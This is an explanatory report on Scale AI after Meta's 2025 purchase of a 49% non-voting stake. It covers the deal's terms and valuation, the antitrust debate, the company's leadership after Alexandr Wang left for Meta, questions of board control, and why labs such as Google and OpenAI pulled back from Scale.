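# Scale AI's leadership and business after Meta's 2025 investment and Alexandr Wang's departure

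## What did Meta buy from Scale AI in June 2025?

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with training data, the examples their models learn from. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. As part of the deal, the two companies agreed to do more data work together, and Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to build a new AI team at Meta. Scale stayed a separate company. Its chief executive as of 6 December 2026 is Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive. In July, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported his appointment, and *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (Scale AI, 2026), posted on 1 December, lists him under that title.

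### The business before the deal

Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016, when Wang was 19 and studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025). They sold data labeling, in which people write, mark up or grade the examples that developers use to train or test an AI model. Early on, workers drew boxes around a pedestrian or a dog in a street photograph so that a self-driving car could better predict what was in front of it. General Motors and Toyota have been customers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk already matched freelancers with small online jobs like these, but Scale offered AI developers a more tailored service.

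Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, brought a second, richer market. After initial training on large amounts of text, a language model goes through post-training, in which it learns from selected examples and human judgments. Models that already write fluently about organic chemistry still need people who can tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one, and far fewer people can do that than can find the dog in a photograph. Reuters, in a report republished by Ada Derana as *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), described Scale's trainers as specialists ranging from historians to scientists, some with doctorates, and said that one annotation could cost as much as $100.

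The same report, citing unnamed sources, put Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million and said that most of it came from makers of generative AI models. Besides supplying data to these companies, Scale had a newer applications business, which builds and runs AI systems for companies and governments. Jason Droege, who took over from Wang as interim chief executive, wrote in a public letter that Scale had been building this business "long before this deal". He had an obvious reason to say this to nervous customers, but O'Brien also noted that Scale had already won military contracts to supply AI tools to the Pentagon.

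Wang told the venture capital firm a16z in an interview that AI progress comes from computing power, data and algorithms, and that Scale was "building the data foundry for AI", doing for data what Nvidia does for computing power. If that is right, a lab with money and chips but disappointing models might well want more control over its data supply.

### The terms and the price

Scale announced the investment on 12 June 2025. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, gave the exact sum as $14.35 billion and said the agreement would "substantially expand" the commercial relationship between the two companies. Meta's spokesperson told Axios that the companies would deepen their work "producing data for AI models" (*Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025). Neither statement gave the value or length of the commercial contract. According to *Meta Befriends Scale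 AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta also received "priority access" to Scale's data operations, but the companies' own statements do not include that claim.

Scale had roughly 1,500 employees, Axios reported, and only a small number were to follow Wang to Meta. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board.

The valuation follows from the price and the size of the stake:

$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion

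The deal valued Scale at "over $29 billion," according to the company's announcement. That was a little more than double the $13.8 billion valuation at which Scale had raised $1 billion a year earlier from investors including Amazon and Meta, according to *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal* (Paoli, 2025). The new valuation was about 33 times reported 2024 revenue, up from about 16 times. Because Meta was the only buyer and was also hiring Scale's founder, Wang, the price doesn't show how the market valued a data-labeling company. How much an investor with no interest in hiring Wang would have paid is unknown.

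Several reports from that week give a sum other than $14.3 billion. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) reported "around $14.8 billion" on 11 June, when neither company had confirmed anything. The next day's Axios story reported "around $15 billion in cash", citing unnamed sources. Reuters still reported $14.8 billion after the announcement. These look like early or rounded versions of one price rather than separate payments, although none of the reports explains the half-billion-dollar gap. The $14.3 billion figure comes from Scale, and the law firm's more exact number supports it.

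In its quarterly report for the three months to 30 June 2025, Meta (2025) said it had completed the deal in June and booked $13.79 billion "out of the total consideration" as an equity investment. That leaves roughly $0.56 billion of the $14.35 billion, and Meta did not say in that note what it was for. It could plausibly have been pay for the people who moved or advance payment for data, but that is speculation.

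### Where the money went

Meta's $14 billion probably went to Scale's equity holders rather than to the company to spend, although most coverage called the deal an "investment in Scale". Wilson Sonsini said that Scale would distribute the proceeds to its shareholders and to holders of vested equity (staff who had already earned their stock awards), who would also keep their stakes. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* described the payment as a dividend, structured so that venture funds could return some cash to their own backers and still profit if Scale grew.

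*Meta Befriends Scale AI* gave a slightly different account, in which only "some of the funds" would go to shareholders and Scale would use the investment to "accelerate innovation and strengthen strategic partnerships". None of the three accounts includes a figure for how much Scale kept. The law firm's wording, which omits "some", and Newcomer's description of a dividend both suggest that Scale paid out most or all of the money. The amount it kept matters a good deal for its later finances, because Scale could have withstood the loss of several large customers for years if it had kept $14 billion, but not if it had paid the money out.

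The distribution also helps explain why the investors agreed. They were losing the founder they had backed, but they received cash comparable to the company's previous valuation and still owned about half of the business.

### Who holds the votes

A non-voting stake gives its holder a share of a company's value but no say in its decisions. A Scale spokesperson said that Meta would have no voting power, according to the summary of CNBC's reporting in OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. Meta told its investors the same and added that it did "not have significant influence over Scale AI's operations". Because Meta claims no significant influence, it does not use the equity method of accounting, which would require it to include a share of Scale's profits and losses in its own results.

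While the deal was pending, Newcomer reported that Meta would transfer the voting rights on its 49% stake to Wang, who had not had voting control of Scale before. If so, a senior Meta employee would hold many of Scale's votes even though Meta itself held none. The report relied on one unnamed person familiar with the terms, and Meta described the shares in its filing simply as non-voting. The claim still deserves some weight because it bears directly on how independent Scale was, and the two companies' brief statements don't rule it out.

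### Why Meta wanted Wang

Meta released the first of its Llama 4 language models in April 2025, and they fell short of expectations. That month it also previewed the largest, Llama 4 Behemoth, as one of the smartest models in the world, but it still had not released it by mid-June. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted a new team to pursue "superintelligence", a loose term for AI that exceeds human intelligence.

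*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarizes a podcast in which Zuckerberg and Wang described how Wang was hired. Zuckerberg messaged Wang in April 2025 to ask for advice, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was "talent density", meaning a few very good people instead of a large staff. The second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory" of Llama 4, and that he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

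That account comes from two people who, sixteen months later, have every reason to make an expensive decision sound well considered. Reports from 2025 support the part about Llama, but they make it seem less likely that Wang was the only candidate. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reported that unnamed employees had described Meta's AI lab to Fortune as "dying a slow death", that its research chief Joelle Pineau had stepped down, and that Zuckerberg had discussed buying other AI companies, including Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity. Meta was looking for leadership in several places at once. The investment was also unusual for Meta, which had largely avoided big investments in startups and preferred to build things itself, according to *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang* (Nusca, 2025).

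Scale did not make AI models, and Axios reporter Ina Fried called it "an unusual target" for a superintelligence project because it had built its business on the manual side of AI. But Wang had experience working with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all Meta's rivals, as Paoli pointed out. That experience also alarmed some of those rivals, which began to pull back from Scale within days. In October 2026 Witman described Wang as Meta's chief AI officer and the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

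### An "acqui-hire", and the question of merger review

Nusca called the Scale deal the world's most expensive acqui-hire, which is the purchase of a company to get its people. Most commentators grouped it with three deals from 2024: Microsoft's with Inflection AI, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. In each of those, a large company hired a startup's leaders without formally buying the startup.

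The deal resembled an acquihire more in its motive than in its structure. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid about $650 million in a deal that also let it use Inflection's models. Meta hired only a handful of Scale's 1,500 employees and paid more than twenty times as much for about half of the company's equity. But Meta was already one of Scale's biggest clients and could have ordered more data without buying shares. The price is hard to explain unless hiring Wang accounted for a large part of it.

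The label matters because a purchase that gives the buyer control can require a review by the US antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. Meta's purchase required none, according to *Meta's $14.8B Scale AI deal seen as new test for AI partnerships* (2025), a Reuters story published by Daily Sabah. The agencies can still investigate if they think a deal harms competition or that the parties designed it to avoid review. Axios pointed to two provisions of the Clayton Act that can apply even when the buyer doesn't gain control, section 7 on mergers and acquisitions and section 8 on people who help run two competing companies, but said regulators had rarely used this authority. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, told Reuters that taking a minority non-voting stake was smart and gave Meta "a lot of protection".

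Public Citizen's *FTC Should Investigate Meta-Scale AI Deal*, a letter from twelve advocacy groups that Axios (2025) reported on 7 August, called the deal's structure "a deliberate attempt to evade FTC scrutiny". The groups' evidence was circumstantial: the stake was just under half, other technology companies had done similar deals, and Meta was already fighting an FTC lawsuit over earlier acquisitions. This evidence also fits a commercial explanation, that an outright takeover would have frightened off Meta's competitors, on whom Scale's data business depended. Reuters read the structure partly in this way, as an attempt to avoid cutting competitors off from Scale or giving Meta a view into their operations. Both motives may have played a part, and no internal document has surfaced in this coverage that would settle the question.

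The groups also argued that, whatever Meta's motive, it could now restrict its rivals' access to an essential input or learn their plans through Wang's board seat. They cited the government's own merger guidelines, which warn that even a partial stake can influence a company or expose sensitive information. The concern about access looks weaker than the one about information, since the rivals chose to leave Scale and other suppliers were eager to take their business. Two people familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that Scale would restrict what Wang could see as a director, but outsiders had no way to check.

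The agencies did not stop the deal, which closed within the month. The FTC declined to comment to Reuters at the time. Earlier deals gave Meta little reason to fear enforcement. Amazon's arrangement with Adept had closed without further action, and the FTC had taken no enforcement action against Microsoft over Inflection more than a year after opening its inquiry.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said on 16 January 2026 that the agency would look at acqui-hires. Three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), took up his statement in a letter of 4 February that called the Scale deal and two later ones, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq, "de facto mergers". They asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law, and cited a federal rule that requires regulators to disregard any device meant to avoid the duty to comply and to judge the transaction by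 its substance. Their list of investigations the agencies had already opened into such deals named Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's arrangements from 2024, but not Meta's purchase of the Scale stake.

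## Who has led Scale AI since Wang left?

Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive in June 2025. Francis deSouza replaced him on 10 August 2026, and a new chief financial officer, Paul Vogel, starts on 11 January 2027. Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer but also chairs Scale's board, which makes it harder to say who controls the company.

### Droege's 14 months as interim chief executive

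Droege had spent much of his career outside AI. He helped launch Uber Eats and worked at the venture capital firm Benchmark, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s investment doesn’t change Scale AI’s priorities, says new CEO* (2025). He was also an executive at Axon, which makes the Taser.

Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) describes the staff meeting where Wang handed over to Droege, the day after Scale announced the deal. Many employees thought Wang had already left. He began to cry while telling them how he had started the company, then introduced Droege. The meeting ended after 30 minutes with no questions from staff. Roughly ten employees followed Wang to Meta, so Droege took over nearly all of Scale's staff, along with customers who had good reason to be nervous.

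In the public letter that Scale AI posted that month, Droege wrote that the deal was "not a pivot or a winding down" and that Scale remained independent. He called data "the foundation of our business today" but promised to "double down" on applications, "because that is where we see the future". Forbes reported eleven months later that Droege's "first order of business" had been to shift investment away from data labeling and toward helping companies and governments build their own AI applications. Droege was right that Scale wasn't winding down, but it seems fair to call this shift a pivot.

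At an Axios conference in September 2025, Droege said, "We've grown every single month since the deal happened." The claim is hard to check because Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* does not specify whether he meant revenue, and growth measured from the deal onward leaves out whatever Scale lost right after it. In a hypothetical case where monthly revenue dropped by a third in June and then rose 2% a month, Droege's statement would be true, but September revenue would still be nearly 30% below its old level. Scale later told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up from $870 million, which is consistent with annual growth but doesn't show whether Scale grew every month after the deal.

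At the same event, Droege said many business leaders thought they could "drop a model in", get fast results and start cutting jobs, an idea he called "preposterous". In January 2026, he discussed the difficulty of deploying AI inside large organizations at an event in Davos (Heath, 2026, *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*). By May, he had written a memo on the same theme, "The Reliability Race", for his roughly 1,300 employees, and told Axios that AI is often too unreliable for critical use by businesses, the military and government.

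Droege's reasoning came from conversations with customers, who told him that a product could work very well most of the time and still make huge mistakes that put people off adopting it. Their concern is rare failures rather than average ability, so a more capable model addresses it only if its worst errors also become rarer. But Droege gave Axios no failure rates, and his company is paid to fix the problem he described. He wrote in the memo that reliability "depends on human intelligence", and that Scale's engineers would supply it by working with each customer's systems. His diagnosis may be correct, but it is also a sales pitch, and the interview isn't much evidence either way.

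Droege still had "interim" in his title in mid-May 2026, although Forbes reported that people inside Scale saw him as its long-term leader. Eleven weeks later, the company gave the permanent job to someone from outside. In its announcement, Scale said Droege would help with the transition "over the coming months", but it did not mention a role for him after that, explain why the board had looked outside, or say whether he had wanted the job.

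### Francis deSouza

Scale AI (2026) announced deSouza's appointment on 30 July. He has two degrees in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT, and founded two companies that Microsoft and Symantec bought. At Symantec, a security software company, he became president of products and services. He then ran Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, and was later chief operating officer and president of security products at Google Cloud.

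The announcement credits deSouza with raising Illumina's revenue to more than $4.5 billion, but doesn't mention that he resigned in June 2023 after the activist investor Carl Icahn campaigned against Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company. Antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe had also opposed the purchase. That history is somewhat relevant to Scale because three senators have called its deal with Meta a "de facto merger".

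DeSouza said his priorities were "getting Scale's solutions into more businesses and governments", supplying AI labs with the best data, and proving the company's value through results. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* presented the hire as a sign that Scale now sees itself as an enterprise AI company. DeSouza told Axios that demand for data labeling would keep growing alongside demand for applications.

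Any incoming chief executive would almost certainly have told the data customers the same thing. Axios' reading fits better with deSouza's background at Google Cloud, which sells to businesses and governments. It also fits better with Wang's endorsement, in which he praised deSouza for understanding "what it takes to serve both enterprises and governments" and did not mention AI labs.

Axios also asked deSouza about slowing AI down, after a major security breach involving an OpenAI model had alarmed the industry and several technology executives, including founders of leading labs, had signed a letter supporting a slower pace. DeSouza didn't endorse a slowdown. "You have to build responsibility into whatever pace you're going at," he said. His answer is compatible with any pace, which suits a company that sells both to the labs and to organizations worried about what the labs' models might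 do.

His most visible change since August has been hiring a new finance chief. In the statement on the hire, he again mentioned both businesses, saying Scale would expand its applications work and "deepen" its work with AI labs.

### Paul Vogel, and why a public offering matters

On 1 December 2026, Scale named Vogel to succeed Dennis Cinelli. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) reports that he is deSouza's first hire to the top executive team. Vogel spent two decades as an investor and research analyst, including at Barclays and AllianceBernstein, before joining Spotify in 2016. He was Spotify's chief financial officer from 2020 to 2024, and most recently held the same job at VF Corporation, the parent of The North Face and Vans.

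Vogel's public case for Scale is much like Droege's. "The hard problem in enterprise AI is no longer capability. It is proof," he said in Scale AI's announcement. He told Estrada that customers want to know how to get a return on what they have spent on AI, and that Scale can help them no matter whose models they use.

He also helped design Spotify's 2018 direct listing, which put the company's existing shares on a stock exchange without the usual sale of new ones through banks. Hiring him raises the question of whether Scale will go public. Vogel told Estrada it was too early for that, and that the first goal was to get the new management team "up and running".

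Before the Meta deal, investors expected Scale to go public and were promoting it that way in 2024, according to Newcomer. After news of the deal broke, a person at one of Scale's later-stage backers told Newcomer, "There's not a future of Scale as Scale," and regarded the transaction as essentially an exit. A successful listing would be good evidence against that view. Outsiders would also learn much more about who runs the company, because companies listed in the United States have to name their directors and disclose how many votes their largest holders have, which Scale doesn't have to do while it is private.

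### Who controls Scale?

Droege and then deSouza have managed Scale day to day, and neither came from Meta. Control of a company also usually depends on who holds the votes and who sits on the board, and both are less clear at Scale.

On Scale's account, Meta's 49% carries no votes, so the owners of the other 51% hold all of them. If each of their shares has one vote, an investor who owns 10% of the company controls about 20% of the votes:

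10 ÷ 51 ≈ 19.6%

If Meta instead transferred its voting rights to Wang, as Newcomer's unnamed source expected, he would start with 49% of the votes, again assuming one vote per share. He would then need only a little over 1% of the company in his own name for a majority, and as a co-founder he very probably owned more than that.

He could then decide almost any shareholder vote alone. But the terms may have changed before the deal closed, and Scale could clear this up by publishing who holds its voting rights.

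Wang's place on the board is better documented. In June 2025 Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, called him "a member of the company's Board of Directors" and compared him to "any outside director". The July 2026 announcement of deSouza's appointment called Wang "Chairman of the Board". Neither document gives the date he became chairman, so he may have taken the position during those 13 months or already held it in June 2025. Neither names the other directors, and without a list it's impossible to tell whether any of them could outweigh him.

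Scale AI has rules for conflicts of interest. Lennon, whom the company lists as its general counsel, and Levinson wrote that Wang would have no part in daily management, including any work with customers. Directors must protect confidential information, and the company's guidelines provide for directors to recuse themselves from matters in which they have a conflict. The guidelines explicitly cover exposure to competitively sensitive information.

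These rules sensibly address the worry that Wang might learn what Meta's rivals are building. Their weakness is that Scale enforces them itself. The statement does not specify who decides when Wang has a conflict, or whether he receives board papers on the subjects he steps away from. It also describes the role of an ordinary director. A chairman normally helps set the agenda and runs the meetings, so he would have to step aside more often, and from a more central role, to provide the same protection.

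Lennon and Levinson added that Wang has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of loyalty, to Scale's "employees, investors and customers" as well as to the company. Under US corporate law, directors generally owe that duty to the company and its shareholders, the largest known of which is Meta. Customers usually have to rely on their contracts, so a customer lab that believed Wang had favored Meta probably could not sue him for disloyalty based on that statement.

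Wang can stay out of daily management and still take part in the board's biggest decisions, such as choosing the chief executive. Droege wrote in his June 2025 letter that Wang "and the Board" had chosen him. A year later the board picked deSouza with Wang listed as its chairman, and Wang endorsed him in the press release. Scale has not said whether Wang voted on deSouza or recused himself, and nothing in its published rules would clearly have required him to do so. So a Meta executive very likely had a say in who runs Scale, but that doesn't mean he used it on Meta's behalf. He also founded Scale and presumably cares what happens to it.

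Droege's description of Scale's relationship with Meta was too simple. In July 2025, he told Bloomberg (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025) that Meta had "no preferential access" and was a customer like any other, and that this was "the extent of the relationship". His denial of preferential access contradicts the report that Meta had received "priority access" to Scale's data operations, and he was in a position to know. But Meta can't be just a customer, because it owns 49% of Scale and employs Wang, who sits on Scale's board. Tech Edition's account of the interview adds that Meta would gain no additional board seat, though Wang's could already be counted as Meta's.

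Meta has some financial reason to leave Scale alone. It holds 49% of the company's value, so it gains when Scale sells to other labs and loses when they leave, and visible interference would drive them away. That incentive is limited because Meta badly wanted better models, and an advantage over OpenAI or Google could easily be worth more to it than a few hundred million dollars of Scale's revenue. The two companies' interests would conflict most if, for example, Meta and a rival both wanted the same scarce group of experts, or if Scale had to set the price of Meta's own contract. Outsiders would be unlikely to see these decisions.

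## Which AI labs pulled back from Scale, and was the Meta deal the cause?

In June 2025, the press reported that Google, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft were leaving Scale or cutting back their work with it. Only OpenAI confirmed that it was doing so. The Meta deal very probably turned Google's gradual search for other suppliers into a decision to leave. It had much less to do with OpenAI's departure, which had begun months earlier. xAI's and Microsoft's actions and motives are less certain.

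### Why a lab would worry about its data supplier

A lab that buys training data from an outside company reveals something about its plans. Customers often share proprietary data and prototype products with Scale while its workers label data for them, according to a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana. If a lab orders several thousand worked solutions to tax law problems, anyone who sees the order can guess that its current model is weak at tax law and that it wants the next one to be better. The grading instructions would also show what the lab counts as a good answer. Five sources told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and road maps to a rival in this way.

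*How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) explains that this information is valuable because a good method gives a lab a lead only until the others find it. Labs closely guard what they ask their experts to do, but they tend to arrive at the same methods eventually. Meta was behind in mid-2025 and had more to gain than most from learning other labs' methods early.

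Meta's stake carried no voting rights, and owning shares doesn't entitle a company to read customer files. A former Scale employee told Forbes that colleagues still worried about what Meta might learn from past projects, even though most contracts required Scale to delete the data when a project ended (Nguyen, 2025, *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*).

Former Scale employees could still remember a lab's plans after its files were deleted. Ruben Mayer, Scale's former senior vice president of generative AI product and operations, followed Wang to Meta. He oversaw data operations teams there and left after two months, according to *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* (Zeff and Temkin, 2025). Someone in his old job would presumably have known a good deal about what rival labs were ordering. There is no evidence that he passed any of it on, and confidentiality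 agreements may well have covered it. But leaving Scale after the deal could protect only a lab's future plans, because the people who knew its earlier ones had already moved.

### Google

Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, according to Reuters' sources, out of total revenue of $870 million:

150 ÷ 870 ≈ 17%

One source said Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. Five sources said that after news of the Meta deal broke, Google planned to cut ties with Scale. It talked to several of Scale's competitors that week and wanted to move all its key contracts. Two sources said it could do so quickly because of how these contracts work.

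Google never confirmed any of this publicly. Its spokesperson declined to comment to Perrigo but pointed him to published reports of the wind-down, which a company would be unlikely to do if it thought they were wrong. A Scale contractor who had worked on Google tasks told Business Insider, in an interview Nguyen cites, that the work "may have dried up almost completely". Nguyen's article and Zeff and Temkin's both state that Google itself said it would leave, but Reuters, which Nguyen cites, had only unnamed sources for that. It seems safe to conclude that Google cut back sharply, but less safe to conclude that it ended every contract.

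Three of Reuters' sources said Google had been trying for over a year to spread its work among more suppliers. Garrett Lord, chief executive of the Scale competitor Handshake, told Perrigo that each leading AI company spends around $1 billion a year on data from people. If Google spends roughly that much, Scale was due to get only about a fifth of Google's 2025 budget for this data, so Google already had other suppliers it could turn to.

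But the $200 million Google planned to spend with Scale was a third more than it had spent the year before, and companies don't usually plan to spend more with a supplier they are about to drop. Google's earlier diversification explains why it could leave quickly, and the Meta deal is the best explanation of why it wanted to. The main weakness in this argument is that the $200 million figure comes from one person.

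### OpenAI

OpenAI's departure is the best documented of the four, and the one the Meta deal explains least. Just after the announcement, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, indicated at a conference in Paris that it would remain a Scale customer, saying it didn't want to "ice the ecosystem" whenever one company bought into another. Within a week, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was phasing out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*).

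The spokesperson said that OpenAI had started winding down its work with Scale before the deal, and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. It wanted more specialized data to build models that imitate human reasoning and agents that carry out tasks with little user input.

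OpenAI had some reason to play down Meta's role, since few companies like to admit that a competitor's purchase forced them to act, but earlier reports support its spokesperson's account. Days before the spokesperson's statement, Reuters' sources had said that OpenAI decided to pull back several months earlier, and Forbes had reported much the same. These reports came out before OpenAI needed an explanation for leaving.

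Friar's remark is harder to explain. She may have been polite about a supplier that OpenAI had already decided to drop. Or OpenAI may have meant to keep Scale as one of many vendors, as Reuters understood her to mean, and then changed its mind once Meta owned half of it. If so, the deal led OpenAI to stop using Scale rather than just use it less. Either way, Scale probably lost little money directly from OpenAI's departure, because OpenAI spent far less with it than Google did.

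### xAI and Microsoft

One source told Reuters that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was looking to leave Scale. xAI did not respond to Reuters. Three contractors who had worked on xAI projects told Business Insider that their work had stopped since the announcement, Nguyen reports. Contractors can't see whether a customer has ended its contract, and projects can pause for ordinary reasons. Still, several xAI projects stopped in the same week as the deal, which suggests that the two were connected.

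The evidence on Microsoft is weaker. Fortune's *What Meta might see in Scale AI* (2025) listed Microsoft as a customer a few days before the deal. Reuters then reported that Microsoft was "backing away", but did not say how much it had been spending, how far it was cutting back or why. Microsoft declined to comment.

### Did Scale have a quality problem?

OpenAI's explanation, that Scale lacked expertise, fits how the market was changing. Scale's early contractors were mostly in lower-income countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines, and earned pennies per task. By 2025, Perrigo reports, the most lucrative data came from people with doctorates who wrote down each step in solving a problem so that a model could learn to reason the same way. Scale also recruited experts, through a platform called Outlier. Its competitors Surge and Mercor had relied on highly paid specialists from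 the start, according to Zeff and Temkin, and were growing quickly.

Fear of leaks to Meta does not seem to have been Scale's only problem, because Meta, the one large AI developer with no reason to share that fear, also used other suppliers. In August 2025, five people told Zeff and Temkin that TBD Labs, the core group in Wang's new organization, was using suppliers including Surge and Mercor to train its next models. Several sources said researchers there thought Scale's data was low quality and preferred the other two.

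Labs commonly use several suppliers, and Meta had worked with Surge and Mercor before TBD Labs existed, so its use of them is by itself weak evidence of dissatisfaction with Scale. A Meta spokesperson also disputed that Scale's data had quality problems, but Meta had just bought almost half of the company and had an interest in defending it. When asked about Meta's use of competitors, Scale's spokesperson pointed to the original announcement that the two companies would expand their commercial relationship, which doesn't answer the complaint. The researchers' reported preference is the best independent support for OpenAI's account, and it suggests that Scale would have lost some of its most demanding work even without the deal.

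Careless security may have been another reason to leave. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, a system contractors called "incredibly janky". Reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Scale or its customers had marked some of the documents "confidential", and outsiders could edit some.

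This was a more concrete failure than anything the labs feared from Meta, because a competitor could have read those files without buying a stake in Scale. But it explains the labs' departures less well. Reuters' sources discussed Google's reasons in some detail and mentioned Meta and diversification, but not unsecured documents, and OpenAI's spokesperson talked about expertise. Labs that already knew how Scale handled documents may have found its assurances about Meta harder to believe, but none has publicly given this as a reason.

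The Meta deal probably prompted Google to start leaving Scale, though Google seems to have been looking for alternatives already. The deal may also have sped up OpenAI's exit, and it probably led xAI to pause at least some projects. The shift toward expert data was already hurting Scale and would have continued without the deal.

### Scale's reply

Scale denied that customers had anything to fear. "Nothing has changed about our commitment to protecting customer data," a spokesperson told Perrigo of TIME, which disclosed a technology partnership with Scale. The spokesperson blamed much of the "confusion" on smaller competitors that stood to gain from "promoting false claims". Droege also told Bloomberg that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get no preferential access.

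The complaint about competitors is partly fair, since they made most of the on-the-record comments. But it doesn't account for Google, whose plans Reuters learned from five people familiar with the matter, or for OpenAI, which confirmed its own departure.

A more basic problem with Scale's defense is that a lab could have reason to leave without believing that Scale would hand its data to Meta. It only had to think that the risk was a little higher than before and that other suppliers could do the work. A leak could do enormous damage, and the contracts were easy to move. Scale's promises could lower the perceived risk, but a competitor without a rival lab as an owner would still look safer. Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of the data supplier Turing, told Reuters that "neutrality is no longer optional, it's essential."

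Siddharth had a commercial interest in this argument, since he was selling neutrality himself. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a neutral supplier also has to be good enough, and OpenAI apparently found Scale inadequate before the Meta deal, when Scale was still neutral.

### What Scale's competitors gained

Several competitors said within days that the deal had brought them business:

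- Turing had added potential contracts worth $50 million in two weeks, Siddharth told Perrigo.
- Demand at Handshake "tripled overnight", according to Lord.
- Labelbox would "probably generate hundreds of millions of new revenue" by the end of 2025 from customers leaving Scale, its chief executive, Manu Sharma, told Reuters.
- Ryan Kolln, who runs Appen, gave no figure but compared the disruption to an oil pipeline exploding between Russia and Europe.

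All four had an obvious interest in making Scale's customers think that everyone else was leaving. Their numbers are also weaker evidence than they seem. Potential contracts may never be signed, the two weeks Siddharth cited probably began before news of the deal broke, and Lord didn't say what had tripled.

Sharma's forecast can be compared with Google's budget. If Google had spent its planned $200 million evenly over the year, about $110 million would have been left in mid-June:

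$200 million × 6.5 ÷ 12 ≈ $108 million

Even if Labelbox had won all of that money, it would not have reached "hundreds of millions". Other labs were also leaving, and Lord said their data budgets were rising, so the forecast wasn't impossible. But Labelbox would have needed a very large share of the departing work, and at least three competitors said they were winning that work too.

The evidence for Mercor and Surge is better because it comes from people who know what the labs were buying. A person familiar with the matter told Metz that OpenAI had increasingly relied on Mercor and other suppliers, and Zeff and Temkin had five sources on Meta's use of both companies. Neither relationship began with the deal, though. Mercor and Surge seem to have gained mainly because labs wanted experts, which again suggests that labs cared about quality as well as neutrality.

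Some of the work may have moved in-house rather than to a competitor. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters that many labs now wanted to hire their own data labelers to keep their data secure. That suited Mercor, which also builds technology for recruiting and vetting candidates, but it is a natural response to the same fear, because a lab that labels its own data doesn't have to worry about who might buy its supplier.

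### Who buys data from Scale now?

Meta and Scale had reason to expect these losses. While the deal was pending, Newcomer reported that Scale was "surely set to lose business" from Google and OpenAI, and that Meta had argued its own sales team could more than make up for the lost business. Droege later told Forbes that Scale had "definitely anticipated turbulence".

Scale says its revenue still rose to just under $1 billion in 2025, but that doesn't show that the labs came back. Scale had almost half a year of normal business with Google before the deal, so even if Google had left immediately and completely, Scale would have lost only about $110 million of Google's planned spending that year. Growth elsewhere could have covered that. The first full year without Google would be 2026.

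Scale was still selling a lot of data, however. In September 2025 Droege told Axios that the applications business was bringing in $200 million to $300 million and that the data business was "very, very large". If the applications figure is close to the total for the year, the data business brought in about $700 million to $800 million. Meta may well account for a good part of that, since it had agreed to expand its purchases as part of the deal, but neither company has published what Meta pays. Heath reported that Scale signed more than half of its 2025 contracts in a single quarter, which could reflect one very large order as easily as a broad recovery.

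A December 2026 report suggests that two of the labs may be customers again. In *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, Faisal (2026) writes that the frontier data team helps improve models for some of the biggest AI labs, "including OpenAI and Google". He credits Business Insider with breaking the news of the job cuts but gives no source for the customer list. The Scale statement he quotes refers only to "our AI lab and enterprise customers".

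Faisal's list may be out of date, because descriptions like this can easily be repeated after the contracts have ended. In July 2025, a month after Reuters reported that Google and xAI wanted to leave, TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* still described Scale's generative AI unit as annotating data for chatbots such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

It may also be right. He writes that several longtime clients "paused" their business after the deal, and a lab that resumed a few small projects would have no reason to announce it. But neither Google nor OpenAI seems to have publicly confirmed that it has returned, and one unsourced phrase isn't enough to establish it. Google's return would be more significant than OpenAI's, because it would mean that the customer with the clearest objection to Meta's stake had decided to tolerate it.

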